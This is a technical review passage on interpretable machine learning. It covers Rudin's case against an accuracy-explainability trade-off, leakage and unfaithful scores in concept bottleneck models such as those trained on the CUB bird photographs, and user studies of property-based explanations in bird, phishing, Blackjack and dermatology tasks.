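Many researchers assume a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The best-known picture of it is in the call for proposals for the Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. It shows a curve of accuracy falling as explainability rises.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticized the curve that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The curve isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. It is also unclear which methods a curve based on real data would compare. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair to interpretable models. Deleting parts of a complex model can create a trade-off, but this doesn't show that the best interpretable model is less accurate.

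Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She is writing mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income, where she says simple models often do about as well as complex ones. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

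Her best-known example is the prediction of whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, takes more than 130 factors into account. An algorithm called CORELS produced this model instead:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
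3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two had similar rates of correct and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS finds such a list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces error by at least one percentage point. The result shows that courts gain little accuracy from the secrecy of COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about complex models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. She also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at this task.

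Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, still describe the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as a known trend, and present a network meant to avoid it. Their network matched or beat ordinary networks of the same design on small images, including MNIST digits. However, an opaque network still makes the decision, and a separate graph explains it through recurring patterns of active neurons. They find these patterns with an algorithm from DNA research. The patterns have no names, so the result doesn't show that named properties can explain decisions without a loss of accuracy.

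### Credit scoring

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released real loan data for a public competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. According to *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), the task was to build a complicated black-box model and explain how it worked, but one team broke the rules by submitting a model that needed no separate explanation.

That team, from Duke, described its entry in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). The data had 23 features that a person could understand without help, so an algorithm didn't have to build its own, whereas a network working from pixels does. The team argued that most algorithms, including those that produce fully interpretable models, perform almost equally well on such data, and so saw no reason to build a black box. Its model adds up risk in two layers, much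 like traditional scoring systems that first combine related questions into subscales. It closely resembles a concept bottleneck model, with subscales in place of detected properties.

The later paper *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and that the Duke entry earned a "recognition award". The awards don't settle the question of accuracy, because the winning team scored highest in a test of how useful its explanations were to a data scientist and how quickly that person could work through them. The evidence against a trade-off is the team's finding that different algorithms performed almost equally well, but it comes from one dataset with unusually clear features.

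### Many equally good models

Rudin and her colleagues have also tried to explain why simple models do so well on tables. Their argument starts from an observation that the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The models that come close to the best one form a Rashomon set:

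R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }

Here F is the family of models being considered, L measures a model's average error, f₀ is a reference model such as the best one found, and ε is the extra error we will accept. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that definitions differ. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), who developed the mathematics, count models that fit the training data well, whereas others count those that do well on new data.

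Noise makes the set larger. Suppose that a tenth of loan applicants have similar records, and that 52% of them will repay. A complex model predicts that this group will repay and is right about 52% of it. A simpler model predicts default and is right about 48%. Over all applicants, the simpler model loses only

10% × (52% − 48%) = 0.4 percentage points

which is four people in a thousand. If there were no noise and everyone in the group repaid, the same mistake would cost 10 points. With noisy outcomes, models can therefore disagree about many people and still have almost the same accuracy.

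Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the rest of the argument:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more, so complex models do worse on new data.
2. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to a simpler family of models, and a larger share of that family is then about equally good.
3. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a good model together with everything close to it.
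4. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. A polynomial with many terms, for example, may have a polynomial with fewer terms close by.
5. The set therefore probably contains a simple model that is nearly as accurate as the best.

Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin thinks he was misled by the simple models of his time. A linear model has to change the predicted risk of rearrest by the same amount for every year of age, although the real risk falls with age and then levels off. An additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature, can follow that shape and still fit on a page. Decision trees also looked worse than they were, because the algorithms of the 1980s built them one split at a time without searching for the best tree. Modern software can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, and can list all the good ones for a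 given dataset.

Her experience agrees with the theory. She worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy. An experiment that compares algorithms on a fixed dataset would not measure this benefit.

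### Why the argument is weaker for pixels

The argument depends on noise, which is usually low in image classification. Two applicants with identical records may behave differently, but, as Rudin points out, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems and that very complex networks dominate computer vision. Most handwritten digits have little noise either, though there are exceptions, such as an unclear four that half of all readers take for a nine.

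The argument also depends on there being a simple model that is nearly as accurate as a complex one. For tabular data, a short rule about age and earlier offences may be that accurate, because someone has already chosen columns that matter. No short rule about the brightness of individual pixels can recognise a striped chest, which may appear anywhere in the photograph, at any size and in any light. Such a rule wouldn't help a layperson either, because a pixel isn't a property. Some part of the system has to turn pixels into properties first, and in a bottleneck model that part is an opaque encoder.

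Recent image results fit this account. Once a strong backbone has turned the pixels into useful numbers, a short list of features loses little accuracy, as ANYBOTTLE shows. The loss is large when people fix the list in advance and it doesn't cover the ways the classes differ, as with the birds.

### Objections that apply to tables too

A table with clear columns doesn't guarantee a small gap in accuracy. In the hardware trojan study, the five measurements of each gate had clear meanings and the data were noisy, but boosted trees still caught many more trojans than the property-based system at a similar number of false alarms. This doesn't refute Rudin, because the property-based system was a vote among 31 collections of decision trees, not a small, optimised model. Rudin also warns that interpretable models take more computing and expert effort to build, so a developer may never find a suitable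 simple model even if one exists.

A simple model may also fail to give a plain reason. A three-line rule about the fan-in of a logic gate is simple, but only an engineer can check it. The Rashomon argument is a reason to expect a short formula over whatever columns the table has, but those columns may mean nothing to the person affected.

Having many good models to choose from also complicates explanations, because a lender that retrains its model may give different reasons for its decisions. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which the same feature had a positive influence in one model and a negative influence in another, though the models were nearly equally accurate. They propose fixing the list of concepts, and how the model assigns credit to them, before training. Explanations from different training runs then use the same terms, though they may still give different reasons.

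*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats the choice as an opportunity, and proposes searching the Rashomon set for models that are also fair, protect privacy and respect cause and effect. It too finds that the evidence for interpretability without losing accuracy is strongest for tabular data.

Rudin has suggested two rules that would shift the dispute from models in general to individual products. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender, for example, would then have to publish its own accuracy gap and could no longer cite a trade-off curve drawn without data.

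## Does the accuracy come from the properties the model names?

An accuracy gap shows how much accuracy a model loses by deciding through named properties, but only if the model does decide through them. Results on the CUB bird photographs give reason to doubt this, because widely used bottleneck models identify far more birds than the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues reached from the recorded properties. Some of the difference may come from leakage, which is class information that the property scores carry beyond what their names describe.

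### How a score for "red wing" can reveal the species

Imagine two equally common species that both have red wings. The true value of "red wing" is 1 in every photograph, so it can't separate them. But the encoder gives the wing 0.87 for species A and 0.83 for species B, and the predictor has learned the rule

lead of A over B = 100 × (score − 0.85)

| Species | True value of "red wing" | Score | Lead of A | Answer |
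|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.87 | +2 | A |
| B | 1 | 0.83 | −2 | B |

The model is right every time, and its explanation, "it has a red wing", is true of both birds. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the answer depends on a difference of 0.04 that no named property describes.

Training does little to prevent this. The usual penalty for a property that is present is −ln(score), which averages 0.1628 for these two scores. If the encoder gave both species a score of 0.85, the penalty would be 0.1625. When the encoder and predictor train together, the model reaches perfect accuracy with a penalty only 0.0003 higher.

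Even a true correction can then make the model less accurate. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is red, the score changes to 1 and the lead rises to 15. The model then answers A for every bird, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

In the notation of information theory, a score ĉ leaks information about the class y if

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where c is the property's true value. In the example, the true value carries no information about the species and the score carries one bit. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, also counts it as leakage when the score for one property reveals more about another property than the true value would. With real networks, researchers can only estimate these quantities. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes artificial data in which the designer controls how much information leaks,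 so that researchers can compare an estimate with a known answer.

A difference between 0.87 and 0.83 may reflect real evidence that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as species A having wings of a deeper red. It is leakage if the encoder raises the score because of A's beak. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers found leakage soon after concept bottleneck models appeared. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee X-rays from only one of the ten signs that radiologists use. With joint training, the typical error in the grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, whichever sign the model had. A predictor that received the true value of the same sign did much worse, with errors from 0.59 to 0.80. The joint model with one sign did nearly as well as the one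 with all ten, which had an error of 0.42, so its single score must have carried far more information than the value of that sign.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for the bird properties. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They acknowledged that saliency methods may not suit this task.

Their models leaked much less when the encoder trained on the properties alone. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that separate training doesn't remove the problem. They deleted every four and five from the MNIST digits and trained an encoder to score two properties, "is a four" and "is a five", which were both false for every remaining image. A predictor then had to decide from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true values are useless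 for this, so the predictor should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The scores varied with each image's distance from the encoder's boundary for "four" or "five", and this preserved some of the layout of the data.

In another experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model's list of properties covered only two of the numbers. Mahinpei and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The true values of the two listed properties allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its scores for those two properties also contained information about the third number.

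An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. In the red-wing example, both species would get a 1 and the trick would fail. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built on such rounded, or "hard", properties. To recover the lost accuracy, they added a side channel for missing information and an encoder that predicts properties one after another. They also proposed a completeness score,

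C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is 1 if the properties c contain everything about the class that the image x does, and 0 if they contain nothing about it. But rounding isn't a full cure either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no properties captured a surprising amount about the digits.

### When the names drop out of the calculation

Many newer systems compute their property scores from a fixed backbone with a single linear layer. Tapli and colleagues point out what follows if the predictor is linear too. Let h be the backbone's numbers, W_c the weights that turn them into property scores, and W_f the weights that turn the scores into class totals. Then

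S = W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = W h

Two linear layers multiply into one, so the model is a linear probe, the same opaque classifier that researchers use for comparison.

Suppose the backbone outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the best total for a sparrow is 3h₁ + h₂. If "striped chest" is h₁ + h₂ and "warm eyebrow" is h₁ − h₂, the predictor gets this total from

2 × (striped chest) + 1 × (warm eyebrow) = 3h₁ + h₂

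Now replace the properties with two nonsense strings, and let "qkfns" be h₁ + 2h₂ and "tihgu" be h₁. The predictor only has to change its weights:

0.5 × (qkfns) + 2.5 × (tihgu) = 3h₁ + h₂

Every photograph gets the same total as before. With enough independent scores, the predictor can do this for any list of names.

Tapli and colleagues tested linear models on 100 ImageNet classes. The models were more than 85% accurate with either random strings or words from an encyclopedia article on Roman law as their properties. Label-free CBM is one system with this design. Most such systems push many of the predictor's weights to zero, which rules out some combinations of properties, but the choice of list still made almost no difference to accuracy in these experiments.

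The algebra shows that the model's accuracy isn't evidence that its scores are correct. A linear layer could still detect stripes very well, and the sentence "its chest is striped" would then be true and relevant.

Tapli and colleagues gave the encoder two layers, separated by a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), so that accuracy would depend on which properties were listed. Nonsense properties now lowered accuracy on the 100 classes by roughly 25 points. Accuracy with sensible properties also fell, from 87.96% with the linear design to 82.27% with the nonlinear one. Distillation from a linear probe recovered only about 3 of the 5.7 lost points.

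A loss of 25 points still leaves a model with nonsense properties right about 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 1% of the time. The algebra suggests why. With the ReLU, the calculation is

S = W_f W₂ max(0, W₁ h)

and the last two matrices still multiply into one. The names matter only because the encoder's training shapes W₁, and a nonsense list apparently preserves less of the useful information. Distillation can't remove what remains, because it trains the predictor to make the most of whatever the scores carry. Tapli and colleagues say themselves that someone still needs to check their distilled models for leakage.

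They also offer a way to judge a list before training. A vision-language model scores every property for an image, and a formula converts the 100 highest scores into shares p that add up to 1. The measure is their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

which is low when a few properties stand out and at most 4.61 when all 100 are equal. With one vision-language model, SAIL, sensible properties for the ImageNet classes scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. With CLIP, the most common choice, the measure hardly works. Sensible properties and Roman law both scored 4.48 on ImageNet, and on the bird photographs Roman law came out slightly better than the real bird attributes, at 4.42 against 4.46.

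### Scores that do not match their names

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, directly examined the scores in models that keep a trained backbone fixed and add the properties afterwards. They call a model faithful if each score tracks the property it is supposed to measure on the images the model has to classify.

They first confirmed that a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it comes from the named properties. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks made of random weighted sums of the backbone's numbers did about as well as bottlenecks made of the same number of named properties from common sources. They attribute this to the backbone's output, whose numbers tend to vary in far fewer independent directions than there are numbers. If they vary in 50 directions, then 50 random sums give 50 equations in 50 unknowns, and the predictor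 can in effect solve for the full output.

For a sharper test, they used computer-drawn objects whose shape, colour and texture they knew exactly. Each of the 36 classes was a combination of these properties, so they also knew the correct rule for assigning classes from properties. They compared a predictor trained on the model's property scores with one that applied the correct rule to the same scores.

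| Source of the property labels | Trained predictor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (another image network) | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (finds objects from a text description) | 100% | 4% |

With Grounding DINO's labels, the model classified almost every object correctly, but someone who took the model's scores at face value would have done little better than guessing, which is right 2.8% of the time.

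A model that consistently swapped "red" and "blue" would behave this way. A trained predictor would learn to reverse the two scores and lose no accuracy, while the correct rule would fail. This fault differs from leakage because the scores need not carry any extra class information, and Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that either can occur without the other. It is just as bad for someone reading the explanation, because the model labels a red square blue and still gets the class right.

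They trace the fault to two sources. One is a shift between the images the encoder learned from and the images it is used on. An encoder that learned "striped" from abstract patterns may not recognise stripes on a small square. Developers can estimate this risk without any property labels by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If it succeeds easily, the properties probably won't transfer. In the experiments, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors.

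The other source is systematic mistakes in automatic labels. Let c̃ be the automatic label, c the true one and f(x) the backbone's numbers. Training still finds the right scores if

E[(c̃ − c) f(x)] = 0

that is, if the mistakes have no correlation with anything the backbone represents. Random errors average out, which is why 25% of them did so little damage. A labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water makes errors that the encoder can learn.

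The drawn objects were an unfair test for Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs, so its 4% probably exaggerates the problem for real images. The proposed diagnosis also needs care. Grounding DINO's errors had the lowest average correlation with the backbone (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer it as a labeller on that criterion. But its scores gave the worst results under the correct rule.

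### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

For real photographs, the audit by Saralajew and colleagues is the most detailed evidence. Most bottleneck models for these birds train on Koh and colleagues' majority-vote lists, one per species. The audit found that these lists agree with the records for individual photographs on only 82% of the image and property pairs, and on 84% of the pairs whose records the worker was sure about. Yet models trained on the species lists match those lists about 95% of the time. An encoder that predicted only the properties visible in each photograph would match about 82%. To do better, it has to predict properties typical of the species but not visible in the photograph, which means recognising the species first.

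The explanation is then circular. "It is a crow because its wings are black" would mean that the model predicted black wings because the bird looked like a crow.

The researchers tested whether two models' predictions depend on their property scores at all. They froze each model and trained a linear probe to identify the species from those scores alone. One model was a jointly trained bottleneck, and the other was a concept embedding model, whose predictor also receives numbers that people don't see.

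| Model | Labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

When each photograph is labeled individually, the concept embedding model is 15 points more accurate than a probe trained on its visible scores. A probe trained on its hidden numbers recovers the difference, so the hidden numbers contain the missing information. The ordinary bottleneck has little hidden information, but its visible scores still allow much higher accuracy than the recorded properties do.

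Rounding the property scores to zero or one makes almost no difference when the property labels are assigned per species. Each species has its own pattern of zeros and ones, so an encoder that recognises the species can output its pattern, and the predictor can map that pattern back to the species even when the scores are rounded.

In the next experiment, Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual backbone, whose scores can depend on most or all of the image, with versions that compute each score from one small patch of a 224-by-224-pixel image. They trained these models only on the properties and again measured species accuracy with a probe.

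| What a score can depend on | Properties matching the species list | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Using the largest patch instead of the whole image lowers species accuracy by 29 points but property accuracy by only 5. The resulting species accuracy of 43% is close to what the recorded properties support. When the researchers also trained the patch model to predict the species, its property scores predicted species more accurately (55%, up from 43%) but described the birds less accurately (70.6%, down from 90.4%).

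Some of the 29 points may be legitimate. A small patch can miss a shape or a pattern that spreads over the wing, and switching backbones changes more than patch size. The researchers therefore offer the experiment as evidence about where class information enters, not as an exact breakdown of the accuracy.

Small patches also make it possible to trace each score to the exact patch that produced it. With labels per species, the patch lay near the right body part for 80% of head properties, 18% of body properties and 1% of tail properties. The model often predicted properties of the belly, wings and tail from the head, which identifies a species well. With labels per photograph, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%. A model restricted to local evidence can still use the wrong patch, and the labels strongly affect which patch it uses.

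The last test works on any model. The researchers blurred the body part that a property refers to and measured how much the property's score fell. For the concept embedding model, the average fall was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered the score by half as much. A score of 0.90 for a striped belly would still be about 0.87 with the belly blurred. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model did respond to the missing evidence, but the scores that a person would check hardly changed. The patch model's scores fell by 0.437, though on a scale from −1 to 1, and mostly when the head was blurred.

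Noisy labels limit all of these findings, since some workers marked properties of body parts that aren't visible. The audit also covers only one dataset and did not test what happens when people correct the scores.

### The case for letting some information leak

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that the campaign against leakage has gone too far. Real lists of properties are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses nothing else can't be accurate. He proposes to allow "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions. The unnamed information R should supply what the properties C leave out,

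I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

and the information about each named property should stay in a known place, where a correction can change it. To encourage this, he adds a term to training that penalises wrong classes after every property score has been set to its true value. The predictor then has to learn to use corrected scores together with the unnamed numbers.

His main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 properties. A hybrid with 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3% of the birds, while a bottleneck without them, trained to leak as little as possible, identified 47.6%. The hybrid detected the named properties about as well, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%, and it benefited more from corrections. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' predictions. On average they shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two copies of the low-leakage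 model with different random starts. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0, and corrections did not help the hybrid.

This is good evidence that leakage needn't make corrections useless, but weaker evidence about explanations. Many unnamed numbers with small weights can together outweigh a few named properties with large ones. For example, 500 contributions of 0.02 add up to 10, while five contributions of 1 add up to 5. Comparing only the largest weights would miss this. The hybrid's lead of nearly 26 points must come largely from the unnamed numbers, so for many birds a sentence listing the top properties would leave out what decided the answer. Debot and Marra's measure would test this directly, because it counts how often the answer stays the same when the unnamed numbers are disabled.

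In another experiment, he trained an opaque network with the extra term but without teaching it to detect any property. Correcting 22 chosen units still improved its answers, and those units had come to track the properties to some extent, with an average AUC of 81%. He reads this as a sign that the training puts information in the right place. But it also means that a network with no bottleneck can pass the correctability test, so passing doesn't show that a model's reasons are faithful.

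The low-leakage model is also a flawed baseline, because it learned from per-species property lists and its encoder could use the species to fill in properties that weren't visible. With 22 properties it scored 47.6%, more than Saralajew and colleagues got from all 112 as people recorded them. Espinosa Zarlenga correctly calls the full set of 112 complete for the per-species lists, since each species has its own pattern. The auditors are also right to call it incomplete when the labels describe individual photographs, because the visible properties usually don't identify the species.

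He argues that when the list of properties is incomplete, even a model without leakage only partially explains its answers. That seems wrong for the decision itself. If a model uses only its named scores, those scores fully explain its answer, however poor the answer is. His better argument is the practical one that people want accurate models, and a partial reason they can check is worth having. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign, and ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the properties.

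### How to read a gap

When scores leak, the published gap understates how much accuracy a model would lose by deciding through the named properties alone. In Galliamov and colleagues' comparison, the basic bottleneck scored 21 points below the opaque model's 91.9% on the birds. If the properties alone support only 37.5%, the gap is 54 points. These figures come from different networks and noisy labels, so the true loss for this list of properties is probably between 21 and 54 points.

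On the X-rays, by contrast, a predictor that receives the true values of all ten signs has a typical error of 0.16, while the models reach only 0.42 to 0.44. The signs could support much better grades than the models give, so leakage isn't needed to explain the models' accuracy, and detecting the signs better might close the gap. But the experiment with a single sign shows that joint training does leak on this task, and a model can leak even if it is no more accurate than its listed signs allow.

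Very small accuracy gaps need the most checking when the list of properties is long, as with Wang and Paschke's 0.15-point gap on ImageNet. A developer can check such a gap without property labels by retraining the model with nonsense strings in place of the property names. If accuracy barely falls, the small gap is not evidence that the named properties are sufficient.

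## Do property-based reasons help people judge a decision?

If a model lists a plain chest among its reasons and a birdwatcher sees stripes, she has caught an error she could not have caught from the label alone. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens, and researchers have run few on property-based systems.

### What would count as help

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. Let a be the share of those cases in which the person using it also answers correctly, and b the share of the other cases in which she answers correctly despite the model. Then

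accuracy of person and model together = 0.8a + 0.2b

If a classifier is right 80% of the time, someone who copies its every answer also scores 80%, because they are always right when it is right (a = 100%) and never right when it is wrong (b = 0%). A low b is called over-reliance, and a low a is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, lists over-reliance and under-reliance as objective measures and trust as a common subjective measure.

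A good reason should raise b without lowering a. Joint accuracy alone can hide a drop in b, because with this model a gain of one point in a offsets a loss of four points in b. A reason that only made people more likely to accept the model's answers could therefore raise joint accuracy even though they caught fewer errors. Likewise, more trust is an improvement only if it rises more for right answers than for wrong ones.

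That people like an explanation is only weak evidence that it helps them judge a decision. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with four versions of an AI assistant. One gave only a suggested finding, and the others added a heat map, a written reason or both. Participants ranked the version with written reasons highest and the one with heat maps lowest. They thought the heat-map version was 17% less accurate, although all four had the same accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, they did 6.2 points worse with the written reasons than with the heat maps.

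Research on credit often measures preference too. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) showed people 32 invented loan decisions, each with two pieces of feedback, and asked which piece would be more useful to the customer. The answers don't show whether a customer could work out from the preferred feedback what would change the decision. Preferences can still guide design. Users of a bird identification app, interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), tended to prefer explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird over ones that only listed its properties.

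### Two species of sparrow

The most informative experiments are the two by Bogani and colleagues, with 705 participants in all. In one, 342 people recruited online each labelled ten photographs as showing either a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow. The model classified eight of the ten correctly. Participants got no feedback, but the five most accurate in each group earned a £5 bonus.

The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw the model's label. The third also saw six properties, such as "striped chest", in boxes that were blue if the model had detected the property and grey if it had not. The fourth could also click a box to reverse it and see whether the label changed.

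| Help | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and properties | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable properties | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The first three figures in the last column come from applying the formula above to the others, and rounding could make them wrong by four or five points.

Both groups that saw properties did significantly better than the unaided group, while the label-only group did not. But neither property group differed significantly from the label-only group. With about 85 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish or rule out a benefit of three or four points over showing the label alone.

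The last two columns also suggest that any benefit differs from the one designers hoped for. People who saw the properties accepted more of the model's right answers. On the birds the model got wrong, they seem to have done worse than people with no help, although none of the differences in that column was significant.

Editing looks more promising at first. Participants reversed 33% of the properties that the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right, so they mostly used the feature as its designers intended. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they edited something and 79% when they didn't. However, 30 of the 86 people who could edit never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's (p = 0.049).

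Excluding the 30 people who never edited makes the comparison unfair, because people chose whether to edit. For their removal to raise the average from 83% to 86%, those 30 must have scored about 77%. The group whose properties were fixed had the same information and scored 82%. The difference may be chance, or the 30 may have been less careful. The label-only group presumably included careless people too, but there was no way to identify and remove them.

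Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because excluding participants who never edited brought no comparable gain in their email experiment. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. There, the odds of a right answer were 1.15 times those of the label-only group with everyone included, and 1.41 times with the people who never edited excluded. Neither difference was significant, but the exclusion raised the ratio in this experiment too. A trial that required a random half of the participants to check every property would settle the question.

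The researchers also excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the unaided group and only nine in the group with editable properties. The people left in the unaided group were therefore probably more attentive than average, in which case the table understates how much the model helped. But the researchers chose photographs that clearly showed all six properties, and checked the correct values by hand. Users would find the properties harder to verify in ordinary photographs.

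### Phishing emails

In the other experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Most people know this task, but the properties were matters of judgement, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Unaided participants were right 76% of the time, compared with 81% of the time with the label and 83% with properties, whether or not the properties were editable. All three kinds of help improved accuracy, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

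Seeing fixed properties helped participants resist the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, those who saw fixed properties were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Unaided participants did about as well as the fixed-property group, so the properties seem only to have offset the harm of seeing a wrong label. Participants who could edit the properties showed no significant benefit on these emails, which is a reason for caution about the result.

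Editing made no difference to accuracy either (82% with it, 83% without). Participants changed 22% of the wrong properties and 9% of the right ones, a weaker pattern than with the birds. This may be partly because the right values were unclear. When two of the researchers independently recorded the properties, they agreed on 90% for the birds but only 74% for the emails.

The model also detected some properties poorly. On 1,000 test emails, it missed 93% of those labelled as urging the reader to open an attachment, so a grey box for that property gave participants almost no information. Participants also read in the instructions that two emails with the same blue boxes could get different labels, because the model took account of how strongly it detected each property. The display didn't show those strengths, so even a participant who agreed with every box couldn't tell from the boxes why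 an email got its label.

Showing properties did not raise trust in either experiment. Among people who edited the properties, agreement that the system could outperform a novice was lower than in the label-only group. This may be a sensible correction, since the model is wrong one time in five.

### How many properties a person can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six properties because of an earlier experiment by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), reported in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. In that experiment, 125 online workers looked at pictures of places and marked which listed properties were present. Software used their marks to calculate scores for four possible classes, and the workers guessed which class the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per class and no properties.

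| Explanation | Properties present that people found | Time per image | Model's answer, from people's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 properties | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 properties | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 properties | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

(The last figure for the example images is the accuracy of people's own guesses.)

With 32 properties, people took more than twice as long as with eight and missed more than 40% of the properties that were present. The properties they marked led to the model's answer only slightly more often than a glance at some examples did, though still much more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

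Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explanations with fewer than 32 properties. They base this limit mainly on preferences, since 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 properties and only 6% chose 64. People already missed more with 16 properties than with 8, so the limit doesn't mark a sudden drop in performance.

Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 properties, and the skin lesion model built with ANYBOTTLE has 447 features. Such a model could show a user only the few properties with the largest effect, which would make the explanation short enough to read but somewhat less faithful to how the model decided.

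### Card players and dermatologists

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested bottleneck models on 104 Blackjack players, mostly university staff and students. The model read the cards, reported properties such as the total of the player's hand and recommended a move. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time if they saw the properties and 84.6% if they saw only the recommendation. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08, and each group had only 13 people. Letting players edit the properties brought no significant gain.

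Their other study asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to tell melanoma from a harmless growth in ten photographs. The model was right about seven of the ten. On photographs where the clinicians edited nothing, they agreed with it 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign that they trusted it too much. Agreeing with the model more often than it was right doesn't prove this, since two good judges can agree often. But because there were only two possible diagnoses, the overall rates of agreement and accuracy imply that the clinicians accepted about nine in ten of the model's right diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones.

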